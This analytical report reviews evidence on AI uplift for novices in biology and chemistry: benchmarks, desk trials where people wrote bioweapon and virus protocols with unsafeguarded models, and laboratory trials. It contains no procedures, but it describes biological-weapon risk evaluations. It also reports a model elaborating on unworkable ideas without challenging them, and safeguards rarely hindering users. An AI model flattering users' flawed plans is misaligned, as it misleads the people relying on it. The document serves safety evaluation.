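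In November 2025, RAND compared the leading models on a range of biology benchmarks and found them close to or above expert level in molecular biology, genetics and cloning. The UK AI Security Institute's trends report, published a month later, is consistent with this. According to Hindustan Times, the institute also found that major models could reliably write protocols for some difficult work in virology and bacteriology. In the institute's comparison with PhD holders, which stops in 2025, models were still catching up in chemistry. The results from onepot-Bench suggest that models can catch up at answering questions without catching up in the laboratory.

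### What the wording of a question gives away

Specialists write nearly all of these questions, which may make a model look more useful to a generalist than it is. A beginner whose batch of pigment has turned brown would tell the model that it was supposed to be blue and ask what happened. A specialist turning the same failure into a test question would already do much of the diagnosis by choosing which details to include, such as the compound, the temperature, the acidity and the order of the steps.

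Test questions can include information that a generalist would not know how to provide. An extreme case in chemistry is the SMILES string, which represents a molecule as a line of text. ChemBench's own chemists needed drawings instead, and a person with a flask of liquid may not know what is in it, let alone how to write it in SMILES.

Guo and colleagues' test gives some idea of how much a specialist's description helps. They paired every picture with a written account of what a competent reader would get from it, then ran seven models on both versions. On whole problems, four models scored between 6.5 and 7.7 points higher with the description than with the picture. The other three scored higher with the picture, by at most 2 points. A generalist can send a picture but often couldn't write that description, so the picture scores are closer to what a generalist would get. By this measure,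 the disadvantage of sending only a picture is fairly small, though it would probably be larger for a phone photo of a messy bench than for a figure chosen for a chemistry problem.

These tests can also understate how much a model would help, because they give it everything in one or a few fixed messages and then mark the reply. In real use, a model could ask the beginner what went into the flask and how hot it got, and recover some of the missing detail. I expect the specialist's wording to matter more than this, but no study described here has measured both effects on the same task.

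### Why chemistry needs tests of its own

Guo and colleagues compare their benchmark with fourteen earlier ones in chemistry and neighbouring fields, but Wang and colleagues write that work on measuring chemical ability is limited and that there is arguably no benchmark that everyone accepts. Both can be right, because most of the existing tests are exams, and few cover the practical abilities that a project depends on.

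Safety testing is more lopsided, because people often treat chemistry as an add-on to biology. When biologists design most of the tests, they concentrate on pathogens and how these spread, and can easily miss chemistry problems such as how a process changes in larger batches.

A list of dangerous substances with a few questions about each is the easiest chemical safety test to write, but a poor one. Public databases show how toxic a substance is and how readily it evaporates, so a correct answer may add nothing to what the user could look up. The list also doesn't test planning or fault-finding, abilities that carry over to substances nobody thought to include. A model could do well by recognising names and still be useless at planning an experiment, or do badly despite being very good at planning and fault-finding. The danger also depends on the quantity and the conditions, which a list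 of names leaves out.

A better test would measure abilities such as planning, which already has some coverage. *LabOPBench* (2026) tests laboratory decisions in general, and Claude Opus 4.7 had the best planning score, 54.7% on 46 questions. No model scored much above half on the 21 safety questions. The best score for monitoring an experiment was just under half, though with 16 questions each answer moves the score by about six points. None of the chemistry benchmarks described here focuses on scaling up, which matters more in chemistry than in biology.

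Spectra, which show how a substance responds to radiation or a magnetic field, are another gap in text-only tests. Chemists use them to check what they have made, so a beginner who can't read one may not know whether the experiment worked. In 2025 the best models were still bad at the harder cases. *GPT-5 achieves state-of-the-art chemical intelligence* reports that GPT-5 scored 70% overall on the ChemIQ benchmark but solved only 3 of 50 problems that used two-dimensional NMR, a common technique for working out how atoms connect, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 10.

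By March 2026, Gemini 3 Flash could work out 51.5% of the structures in *MolQuest* (2026), a different set of spectral problems, while Claude Opus 4.5 could work out between 20% and 30%. Text questions alone would not have revealed the weakness or the wide difference between models.

There is still a reasonable case for putting biology first, because the worst pandemic would be far worse than the worst chemical attack and few people can write good tests. Much of the method, including the grading and the comparison with experts, also carries over. But these reasons concern how much effort each field deserves, and they don't show that a virology score can stand in for a chemistry score.

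### What a score can rule out

For a model's answer to help, the user has to describe the problem well enough, the model has to be right, and the user has to act on the answer correctly. If the model is right 25% of the time, the user can't get good help more than 25% of the time, however well the rest goes. If the model is right 90% of the time, the outcome depends mostly on the user. Someone who manages each of the other two steps 90% of the time gets good help in 73% of cases, and someone who manages each of them 30% of the time gets it in 8%. (This treats the steps as independent and ignores second attempts and half-right answers that are still useful.)

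Low scores used to be informative. GPT-3.5 got about a quarter of ChemBench right, and since those were ordinary course questions, it was fair to conclude that the model could not get a beginner through a chemistry project. GPT-5.6 Sol's 23% on competition problems doesn't support the same conclusion, because most of what a beginner needs to ask is much easier than those problems.

A low score can also come from how someone ran the test. Claude Fable 5, at its highest setting, refused 75 of Wang and colleagues' 800 molecule questions and scored 87.5% with those counted as wrong. When Claude Opus 5 answered the refused questions, the combined score was 96.4%. An evaluator who wants to rule out large uplift has to show that the test measured the model's full ability on a task a generalist would need.

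The best models now score so high on tests of textbook chemistry and written virology troubleshooting that these tests can't rule out large benefits to a generalist. They don't show that a generalist would benefit, however, because they test the model without a user. Choosing a catalyst is one of the few remaining tasks where a low score is evidence against large benefits, but nobody has checked whether a chemist would do better with the same information. A generalist using a current model to choose between two catalysts would still have to run both reactions to see which one worked.

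## Trials with questions and written plans

In a desk trial, people answer hard questions or write a plan, some with a model and some with only the internet, and graders compare their work. Unlike benchmarks, these trials include a user, and they cost far less than teaching beginners to work in a laboratory. Almost all concern biology. The results from 2025 and 2026 look very different from those from 2024.

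### Two trials from January 2024

The RAND and OpenAI trials that Peppin and colleagues reviewed came out in the same month, and neither found a significant benefit. For RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest recruited people ranging from novices to experts and tested two language models. Compared with the internet-only teams, those with one model wrote slightly worse attack plans and those with the other wrote slightly better ones. Both models were public versions that refused some requests, so the study provides little evidence of what a model without safeguards would have added.

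OpenAI avoided part of RAND's problem by providing a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. In its trial, 50 biologists and 50 students answered questions on the steps of creating a biological threat, and graders marked the answers out of 10. With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, and completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41.

The biologists gained more than the students on both measures, but the two gains could each be due to chance, so they are a poor basis for comparing the groups. If the difference were real, it would count against the idea that models help most where training is missing. The biologists may have known better what to ask.

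### Claude Opus 4 and the two-day plan

Later trials used newer models and usually removed the safeguards. The system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes one of them. Outside contractors, in groups of eight to ten, had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had Claude, with its research tools and without its safeguards, but received no coaching in using it. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans against a detailed list of steps.

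The control group averaged 25% of the marks. People with Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller of the two new models, averaged 42%, and people with Opus 4 averaged 63%, which is 2.53 times the control group's score. In the previous round of testing, the ratio for Claude Sonnet 3.7 was 1.53.

The 38-percentage-point gain with Opus 4 is large, but the groups were tiny. The card gives a margin of ±13 points for both the control group and the Opus 4 group. Even on the least favourable reading, that these margins are standard errors (the typical size of the chance error in an average), the gain is about twice its own standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. On the same reading, the 17-point gain with Sonnet 4 could easily be noise.

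The groups with Claude wrote much better plans than the groups without it, but every participant's plan had what the graders called critical failures.

Before the trial, Anthropic had decided that a ratio up to 2.8 would be acceptable and that a ratio of 5 would mean significant extra risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but the company judged it too close to that limit and released the model with stronger protections. The ratio could not have reached 5, because with a control group at 25%, a perfect score from every participant would have given a ratio of only 4.

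Few other companies were running such trials. *Human uplift trials* (2025), a table from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, covers seven developers and lists a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. It evidently doesn't count OpenAI's 2024 trial. Much of the evidence on written plans therefore comes from one company's tests of its own models, though with outside graders.

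### PhD biologists and a virus protocol

Later in 2025, Anthropic reported a different kind of trial for Claude Opus 4.5, in which PhD-level experts had to write the step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Deloitte designed the task and the marking scheme, which included 18 critical failures, any one of which would probably make the protocol useless.

The card also gives results for two earlier models. In the table below, the control scores and absolute differences are calculated from the card's ratios.

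| Model | Score with the model | Control group | Absolute difference | Ratio | Critical failures out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40% | 31% | 10 points | 1.32 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 50% | 27% | 22 points | 1.82 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 34% | 33 points | 1.97 | 5.8 |

Opus 4.5 was barely more helpful than Opus 4 as measured by the ratios, but the absolute difference it made was one and a half times as large. The two measures differ because participants had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and only two in the Opus 4 trial. The people without a model used the extra time to write better protocols, which lowered the ratio. The extra time probably helped the people with Claude too, so the result in the last row can't be attributed to the model alone.

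Anthropic had set its warning levels in advance at a ratio above 2 or fewer than 4.5 critical failures. Opus 4.5 fell just short of the first level and missed the second by more than one failure.

These participants were all trained biologists working on a specialised problem. The nearest equivalent in chemistry would be a polymer chemist planning the synthesis of a drug. These scores are therefore a poor guide to how a capable generalist, such as an engineer, would do.

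### Novices on eight sets of biology tasks

The most detailed evidence on people without training comes from a trial that Zhang and colleagues published in February 2026. The ten participants from mostly non-scientific subjects answered six sets of written questions. They alternated between working with and without models from task to task, so each person's results could be compared under both conditions. The 47 technical participants did the longer tasks, which needed programming, and most did only one, either with models or without.

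Participants had generous time limits, with an hour and a half for each question in four of the sets, four to six hours for tasks in three others, and 13 hours for the longest task. Those with access to models could consult several and compare the answers. The main models were o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Claude Opus 4 added halfway through.

Novices with models answered a little over 17% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% for novices without. That is about three and a half times as high, or a rise of 12 percentage points. The headline figure, "4.16× more accurate" (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. The improvement is big and the questions were very hard, but people with some of the best models of mid-2025, and hours to use them, still got about five answers in six wrong.

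The gain varied a lot between tasks. Scores rose from 5% to 28% on SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test, and from 10% to 41% on a test about practical work with human pathogens. On one programming task they rose from 17% to 78%, while on another both groups scored zero.

Notes that participants wrote afterwards suggest how the models helped. One person in the control group found the available sources far too complex to understand and thought a model could have simplified them. One person with models noticed that Claude and Gemini contradicted each other about an answer and looked elsewhere to settle it. Participants most often named explanations of concepts as the most useful help, followed by finding information, and only 12% named error detection. However, the researchers' analysis of the written responses found that people with models corrected major errors about 37 percentage points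 more often. The interval is wide, from 6 to 67 points, and a language model classified the responses, so this is only weak evidence that error-catching helped more than people noticed.

#### Did novices really beat the experts?

Experts with access to the internet but no model took four of the tests. Novices with models outscored them on three. The novices led narrowly on virology troubleshooting and by 41% to 31% on human pathogens. The experts led by 33% to 25% on the fourth, a test of basic molecular biology methods.

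The comparison isn't quite fair to the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had up to 90. Extra time alone did little for the novices, since those without a model hardly improved over the course of a task. But an expert knows where to look and might have used another hour well. The result shows that, on questions with an answer key, novices with models could reach the level of a specialist with less time.

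Scale AI, the data company that ran the study with SecureBio and two universities, goes further, suggesting in its summary that a few hours with a model can, in some cases, approximate years of studying biology. But someone who had studied biology for years could also notice that an answer was wrong. Novices with models who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time on average, compared with 35% in the control group.

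#### Two results that don't fit

Models gave no benefit on the longest task, a 13-hour virology exercise. The control group scored 58% and the group with models scored 53%, a difference well within chance. This result is hard to reconcile with Scale AI's statement that the largest gaps appeared on longer and more complex tasks.

Zhang and colleagues think this is because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start, so participants had to interpret it but not find it. If they are right, a good part of uplift comes from finding the right source among thousands, and a generalist with a chemist friend who could name the right paper would gain much less from a model. Only 15 people did this task, though, so the explanation needs to be tested separately.

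The other odd result is from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, where the novices with models scored 28% and the best model on its own scored 21%. The researchers take this as a sign that going back and forth with a model helps on open-ended questions. However, a few participants found questions from the exam posted in full online, which could also explain the gap. The team stopped collecting answers to the exam early because of this discovery.

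On most of the other tests, the best model did better alone than when a novice used it. It scored 49% against 25% on molecular biology methods, and 61% against 42% on LAB-Bench. Poor use of the models therefore partly explains why overall accuracy stayed at 17%. A user who accepted the best model's answers would often have scored higher.

#### How far the result carries

The models in this trial had their ordinary safeguards, and 89.6% of the participants who used the models did not indicate any difficulty getting past the safeguards. The researchers conclude that safeguards hardly hindered anyone. The figure is based on what participants chose to write in their notes, so it counts anyone who met a refusal but didn't mention it as having had no difficulty. Participants were also asking about test questions, which can look more innocent than a real project would.

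Ten people supplied the answers for all six written sets. Each answered many questions, so the results measure those ten people well but novices in general much less well. Some participants had already worked on testing models or writing prompts for them, so they may have used the models better than most beginners would.

The effect probably runs in the same direction in chemistry, but its size may differ because it depends on how hard the questions are and how much models have learned about the field.

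### Mythos Preview and the models after it

In 2026 Anthropic repeated the virus trial for Claude Mythos Preview, again with PhD-level biologists who had no background in weapons. Each had 16 working hours over three days. Six people had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed. The company also ran Mythos Preview on the task five times as an agent, with extra tools and no biologist.

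| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial, four days) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than those with only the internet. Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best had two critical failures. Participants did worse with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, which may reflect the shorter trial or chance variation among ten people. A single comparison between successive models is too noisy to show a trend.

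The size of the gain in marks is less certain. On one reading of the card's chart, the average score was 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 in the control group, a gain of 27 percentage points. But *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the card, gives the control group's score as 0.27. The chart also includes the earlier Opus 4.5 trial, which had its own control group, so the two control figures may come from different groups. The new control group had six people, so even the correct figure would be imprecise.

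The last row of the table matters more for generalists. The agent's protocols were about as good as those biologists wrote with the same model, and all five scored at or above the middle of the biologists' range. On this task, then, having a PhD in biology did not visibly improve the protocol. An engineer who gave the agent the same assignment would presumably get much the same protocol, but would have no way of telling which four steps were wrong.

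In a second trial, ten PhD-level biologists had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to construct a scenario for a catastrophic biological agent. Outside experts found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model often elaborated on participants' unworkable ideas without challenging them. This is a serious flaw in an adviser to generalists, who will propose more unworkable ideas than specialists do. Specialists could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios. The card describes no control group for this trial, so the size of the uplift is unknown.

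Later models may give more help. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. It judged that the model still fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

Summify, which publishes machine-written summaries, reports that generalist biologists using Fable 5 designed a protocol against a hypothetical pathogen in 16 hours and outperformed teams of leading specialists. This is weak evidence, because the summary is machine-written and mentions only three teams with the model. "Generalist" here also means a biologist without the particular specialism, so even if confirmed, the result would apply to trained scientists.

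MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, urges Anthropic to run more evaluations with people. It also explains why the company's recent trials reveal so little about non-specialists. Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with basic technical backgrounds, so its assessments now test whether a model can replace or speed up experts. That is a reasonable use of a safety budget, but it means that Opus 4, from May 2025, is the last model in these cards with a reported planning trial on novices.

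### Chemistry has one proper desk trial

For Opus 4, Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own. It prioritised biology and relied on analysis by the British and American government institutes. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had two experts in defence against chemical weapons question the model. Their impressions matched those of the biology panel, whose typical member thought the model saved an expert meaningful time but fell short of a knowledgeable specialist. Two experts' impressions can show what information a model provides, but without a control group they can't measure how much it improves people's performance.

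Several of the experts who questioned Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least. One of them cautioned that people may fail to recognise a model's errors outside their own field. A generalist's own report of excellent help is therefore weak evidence of uplift.

The main exception to this lack of controlled evidence is the trial by Amazon staff and outside weapons experts, which found no technical uplift in chemistry. The trial required a gain of at least a tenth of the scale, but that demanding standard can't fully explain the result, because the 38-point gain with Opus 4 would have easily met it.

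The trials vary in so many other ways that it is hard to tell what caused the different results. Amazon tested a different model, and its participants had some relevant education, so they may have been able to do more with a search engine. Models may also be less helpful in chemistry than in biology. Giving the same people comparable tasks in both fields with the same model would test this. For now, the large gains in the biology trials are a reason to expect some uplift in written chemistry work, but the only trial to measure this directly found none.

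### What a graded plan can and can't show

A better plan helps, because a project with a hopeless plan rarely makes progress. But the average mark is a poor guide to whether a plan would work, because a protocol can earn two-thirds of the marks and still fail at the third step.

The count of critical failures is more informative, and its relation to the chance of having no critical failures matters for forecasts. If each of the 18 critical points goes wrong independently and with equal probability, and the average protocol has *f* failures, the chance that a protocol has none is (1 − *f*/18)^18.

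| Average critical failures | Chance of a protocol with none |
|---|---|
| 5.6 (biologists with Opus 4.5) | 0.1% |
| 4.3 (biologists with Mythos Preview) | 0.7% |
| 1.8 (the level Anthropic would consider notable) | 15% |
| 0.9 | 40% |

Under these assumptions, the progress from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview barely changed the number of workable protocols, but a further drop of 2.5 failures would make a flawless one about twenty times as likely. Success rates could therefore rise rapidly soon after a long run of trials in which every plan fails. Such a run doesn't show that a rise is coming, since the remaining errors may be the hardest to remove. If nearly everyone fails at the same few points, flawless protocols will stay rarer than in the table until a model gets those points right.

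A flawless protocol can still fail in the laboratory. Anthropic notes that the procedure in its own trial is difficult even for experts with a perfect protocol. Graders also can't assess tacit knowledge, because a written plan leaves it out. In chemistry, they would have particular trouble judging whether a plan would scale up, because one that works for a gram may look just as convincing for a kilogram.

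Grading also has weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues found that responses written with models were longer, had more explicit steps and were slightly less clear. Those features might lead a grader to score an essay-style plan too highly, or reveal which group its writer was in. A checklist of specific steps reduces the problem, but a workable approach that the checklist's designers didn't think of could lose marks.

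Written plans can also make a model look less useful than it is. The participants had to hand in a finished document, and the graders counted every error as final. In an ordinary project, people can try the first step, see it fail, and tell the model what happened. Some critical failures would show up on the first afternoon, with only one batch wasted. Others would show up only at the end, or would look like the user's own clumsiness, and a beginner might repeat them for weeks. A desk trial doesn't show which failures are which, because the participants never carry out their plans.

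## Trials in the laboratory

Participants in a laboratory trial have to carry out their plans, so a failed batch counts as a failure even if the plan looked convincing. Such trials are rare because they take months and need a laboratory that beginners can safely use. Hong and colleagues ran by far the largest, with 153 participants, at Active Site in the summer of 2025. Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a pilot with ten. Both took place in biology laboratories.

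### How the Active Site trial worked

The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 26 June and 22 August 2025. A randomising program assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to a control group with only the internet. Active Site paid all participants by the hour, plus a bonus for completing the work.

The tasks imitated making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used low-risk materials. Participants first practised with a micropipette, a tool for measuring very small volumes of liquid. They then attempted three core tasks: keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA into two specified designs (molecular cloning), and using cells to produce a harmless virus. In a fifth task, they measured the amount of RNA in a sample. The main measure of success was completing all three core tasks.

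Each task gave participants a goal but no instructions. For cell culture, they were told how many generations of cells to grow and what share had to be alive. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and pick the right materials from a list that also included irrelevant ones. They could make as many attempts as they liked, but they weren't allowed to study the subject at home or ask anyone for advice.

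The group with models could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. At the start these included o3, Claude Opus 4 and the Gemini 2.5 series, and GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end. None had safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous answers) switched on, so the filters can't explain a small effect. Everyone had four hours of training in using models before learning which group they were in.

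Active Site blocked AI tools for the control group, including the AI summaries in search engines. Four people in that group admitted in an exit survey that they had used AI at least once, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know who had used a model. Participants handed in samples under code names, and two coordinators who took no part in the assessment mixed the two groups' samples before passing them on.

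### Nine people completed the core tasks

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The P value was 0.759, meaning that if models made no difference, about 76% of such trials would give a result at least as favourable to models as this one.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Difference | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | P value |
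|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | +4 points | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | +14 points | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | −3 points | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | +6 points | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | +4 points | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1 point | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |

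The cell culture result, with a P value of 0.059, comes closest to the usual 0.05 limit for statistical significance, but two features of the analysis weaken it. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit. A two-sided test, which can also detect harm, would give a P value of roughly 0.12. They also tested four tasks separately after the warm-up without adjusting for the number of tests. If models had no effect on any of the four, the chance of at least one P value this low would still be about one in five.

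Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in cell culture was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5%, and statistically significant (P = 0.025, again one-sided). But people may have dropped out because the work was going badly, and excluding them weakens the protection against bias that random assignment provides.

Speed is better evidence that models helped. Half of the people with models had succeeded at cell culture by day 31, and half of the control group by day 45. If those who never succeeded are counted as finishing on the last day, people with models were about six days faster on average (P = 0.02). They typically needed three attempts at cell culture, compared with four in the control group, and five attempts at micropipetting, compared with eight.

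Part of the gap in virus production comes from cell culture, because only people who succeeded at that step could go on to produce the virus. Among those who did, 14 of the 53 people with models produced the virus (26%), compared with 9 of 42 in the control group (21%). Counting only these people lowers the risk ratio from 1.54 to 1.23, and with so few people even that difference could easily be due to chance.

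### Why nine completions settle so little

Nine people finished in total, so one or two people could have changed the result. If two more people with models had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate, at 7.8% against 6.6%.

The trial therefore had low statistical power. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that it had a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would mean a success rate of about 12% with models, compared with 6.6% in the control group. So the trial would probably have missed even a near doubling of the number of people who finished. It had a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, which would mean a success rate of about 17% with models.

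The trial gives a more informative estimate of the absolute difference, with a confidence interval from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the control group to 6.9 points in favour of the models. In a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, one of the trial's authors gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. The models of mid-2025 very probably didn't give that much uplift to people like these who had eight weeks to finish.

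Hong and colleagues also estimated an average effect across all five tasks, using a hierarchical statistical model. The model assumes that some participants are more skilled than others and that the effects on each task vary around a shared average. It therefore moves an unusual result, such as the ratio below 1 for cloning, towards the results for the other tasks.

This analysis gave a risk ratio of 1.42 for a "typical" task of the same kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For completing all three core tasks, it gave 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). This second estimate is above 1 even though people with models finished all three slightly less often, because the calculation uses every success and failure on the separate tasks, not only the nine completions. It lies between no effect (a risk ratio of 1) and 1.62, the product of the risk ratios for the three core tasks in the table.

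These estimates are easy to misquote. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a blog summary, describes the figure of 1.4 as an improvement in step-by-step progress, but in the paper it is a ratio of success rates for a hypothetical further task.

The bigger problem is that Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis after they had seen the results. Researchers who can choose among many analyses are more likely to find one that shows an effect by chance. Hong and colleagues tried three other versions of the statistical model and got similar averages, so the estimate doesn't depend much on the version. But all four versions use the same data, and if the group with language models happened to include more people with steady hands, all four would overstate the benefit of language models.

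The best single interpretation of the trial is still that models help modestly. The pooled analysis gives an 85.5% probability that they help at least a little with a typical task, leaving about a one in seven chance that they make no difference or do harm. The trial gives little reason to abandon the view that models don't help, but good reason to lower any estimate that they triple the success rate.

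### Getting started and getting stuck

Most people failed at most tasks, so Hong and colleagues also recorded how far each person got. They divided the four tasks after micropipetting into 22 steps, from starting a task to finishing it. The group with models was ahead at 21 of them, all except the final step of cloning. (Active Site gives 16 out of 17 in its summary, apparently because it divided the tasks differently.) The estimated probability that models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

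Those 21 steps are not independent. Anyone who reached the fifth step of a task had also passed the first four, so a group in which more people start a task will tend to be ahead at the later steps too. The result is closer to four pieces of evidence than to 22, and those four are partly connected because cell culture affected how many people could attempt virus production.

The pattern suggests models were most useful for getting started. A beginner who wants to clone DNA first has to find out the procedure's name and the materials it needs, and many people never got that far. People who had models sent in their first request for cloning materials sooner than the control group did. But they asked for the correct materials at about the same rate, because the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong supplies. The later review of the transcripts also found a lot of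 bad advice.

Starting early has some value even if the project fails, since someone who begins lab work in the first week has more time to learn from mistakes. The trial ended after eight weeks, so it can't show whether the people who were ahead would have finished more often with another two months, or may just have reached the same obstacle sooner.

Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone work may teach sterile technique, or what healthy cells look like, better than text does. That seems plausible, but the comparison slightly disadvantages the models because participants could split their votes among ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The group with models also spent more time using them than on any single website.

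Between the second week and the eighth, people who had models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people in the control group became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the difference wasn't simply due to one group having a harder time.

### Were they capable generalists?

The participants were capable. The 127 who took a test of non-verbal reasoning at the end averaged about 115, which is higher than about five in six people in the general population score. Most participants were studying science or technology, but their typical score on a survey of biology skills was only 3 or 4 out of 30.

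Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, not experienced engineers or physicians. Their average age was about 24, only 22 had a bachelor's or master's degree, and none had a doctorate or a professional degree. The half from biological fields probably also knew more of the vocabulary than an outsider. The third from other sciences and engineering are the closest match to the capable generalist, but the published subgroup analyses don't break results down by field of study.

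Ability clearly mattered. The odds of succeeding at cell culture were 1.9 times as high for people who scored one standard deviation (about 12 or 13 points in this group) higher on the reasoning test. The difference between having a model and not having one was about as large, with an odds ratio of 1.8. The same people also tended to succeed at the hard tasks. Of the 26 people who succeeded at cloning, nine also succeeded at virus production, compared with the four or so expected if they had been no better at it than the rest of their group.

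If clever people got more out of the models, the average result would understate the uplift for a capable generalist. Hong and colleagues found no sign of this in the cell culture results. The estimated benefit hardly changed with reasoning score, and it didn't change significantly with experience of biology or of language models. However, the data are consistent with the benefit more than halving or more than doubling with each standard deviation of reasoning score. The comparison also covers only one task, which more than half of the control group could do anyway. The trial could therefore easily have missed a group that gained more.

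A generalist outside the trial would also work under different conditions. Success was easier in the trial because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy anything, and because the cloning task was simpler than the real procedure. But they had at most 156 hours, couldn't read up in the evenings and couldn't phone a friend who knew biology. According to METR's post, nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effect of models in real use. People may take months to learn to use a model well, and software developers may take as long to build helpful tools around it.

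### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson and colleagues gave their ten participants a much shorter job: three days to put a gene into harmless bacteria so that they would make proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five people had ChatGPT's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Each had two attempts.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 got through all three days, compared with one of the five without. After the second attempt, the totals were four with o1 and three without. Not all of them produced proinsulin, which a chemical analysis found in samples from three people with o1 and two without.

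Differences this small provide almost no evidence about uplift. If o1 made no difference, the gap on the first attempt would be at least this large in o1's favour about a quarter of the time. For the confirmed product, the gap would half the time be at least as large as the one observed. Experts also stepped in when a participant got stuck, sometimes by helping to write a better prompt, so the success rates partly reflect the experts' help. The researchers say that the high completion rate in the internet group shouldn't be taken as a true baseline.

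In an early version of the study, the researchers watched volunteers work with a version of ChatGPT that could see, hear and speak. The volunteers found it distracting and went back to reading text, although the researchers had expected beginners to prefer it. It also kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model did not seem to have this problem, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

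Based on this experience, Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical significance. A single yes-or-no test isn't worth much, they write, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record, at each stage, which mistakes people make and how they react to a wrong answer. That could show developers where a safeguard would work, for example where a model might refuse to explain how to operate certain equipment.

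This is a sensible way to use ten participants, and no significance test would have revealed the red button. But description alone can't show whether people do better with a model. People without one also make mistakes and recover from them, so finding out which group does better requires a comparison with enough participants. Variation among participants is a reason to recruit more of them, not to stop counting successes. A study can do both, as Hong and colleagues did when they recorded the individual steps and included a control group of useful size.

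The pilot's researchers also recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete, since otherwise there is no room for uplift to appear. The Active Site trial came close to this. Very hard tasks are good for detecting a model that turns failure into success, but a modest benefit is easier to detect on a task that about half of people can do. The trial's clearest evidence came from cell culture, which was a task of this easier kind.

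### Is there anything newer?

Both trials used models that are now out of date. Los Alamos used o1, from 2024, and most of the Active Site sessions took place before GPT-5 was available. No study described here has tested beginners in a laboratory with models released in 2026, although unpublished studies may exist. Active Site has said it will repeat its trial, and METR's post calls for a new trial about every six months.

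The UK AI Security Institute's internal studies found that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have access to a model, according to *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer. Taken alone, this doesn't show that the model helped. More than half of Active Site's control group succeeded at cell culture without a model, although experts had expected it to be difficult for people without a teacher. To judge the institute's finding, we would need to know how many of its novices would have succeeded with only the internet.

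Britain also has a new AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the lab's two aims are to speed up research and to make sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The second aim would be a good reason to fund a larger trial with novices.

An experiment by OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, suggests what happens when the user isn't a beginner. They had GPT-5 improve a procedure for molecular cloning over several rounds of laboratory work. Cloning was the one task in which Active Site's participants did slightly worse with models. The two results are compatible, because a professional can recognise a bad suggestion and test a good one properly. But OpenAI measured how well the procedure worked, not how much better people performed,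 so its experiment gives no figure for uplift.

### What this means for chemistry

None of the trials described here took place in a chemistry laboratory, although Active Site says its method could extend to chemical synthesis.

The help with getting started should carry over best. An engineer who wants to make a pigment has to find a suitable method, understand the terms and list the supplies, much as Active Site's participants did. This is mostly reading and asking questions. Even this carryover is somewhat uncertain, because the Amazon study found no technical uplift when people planned chemical projects on paper.

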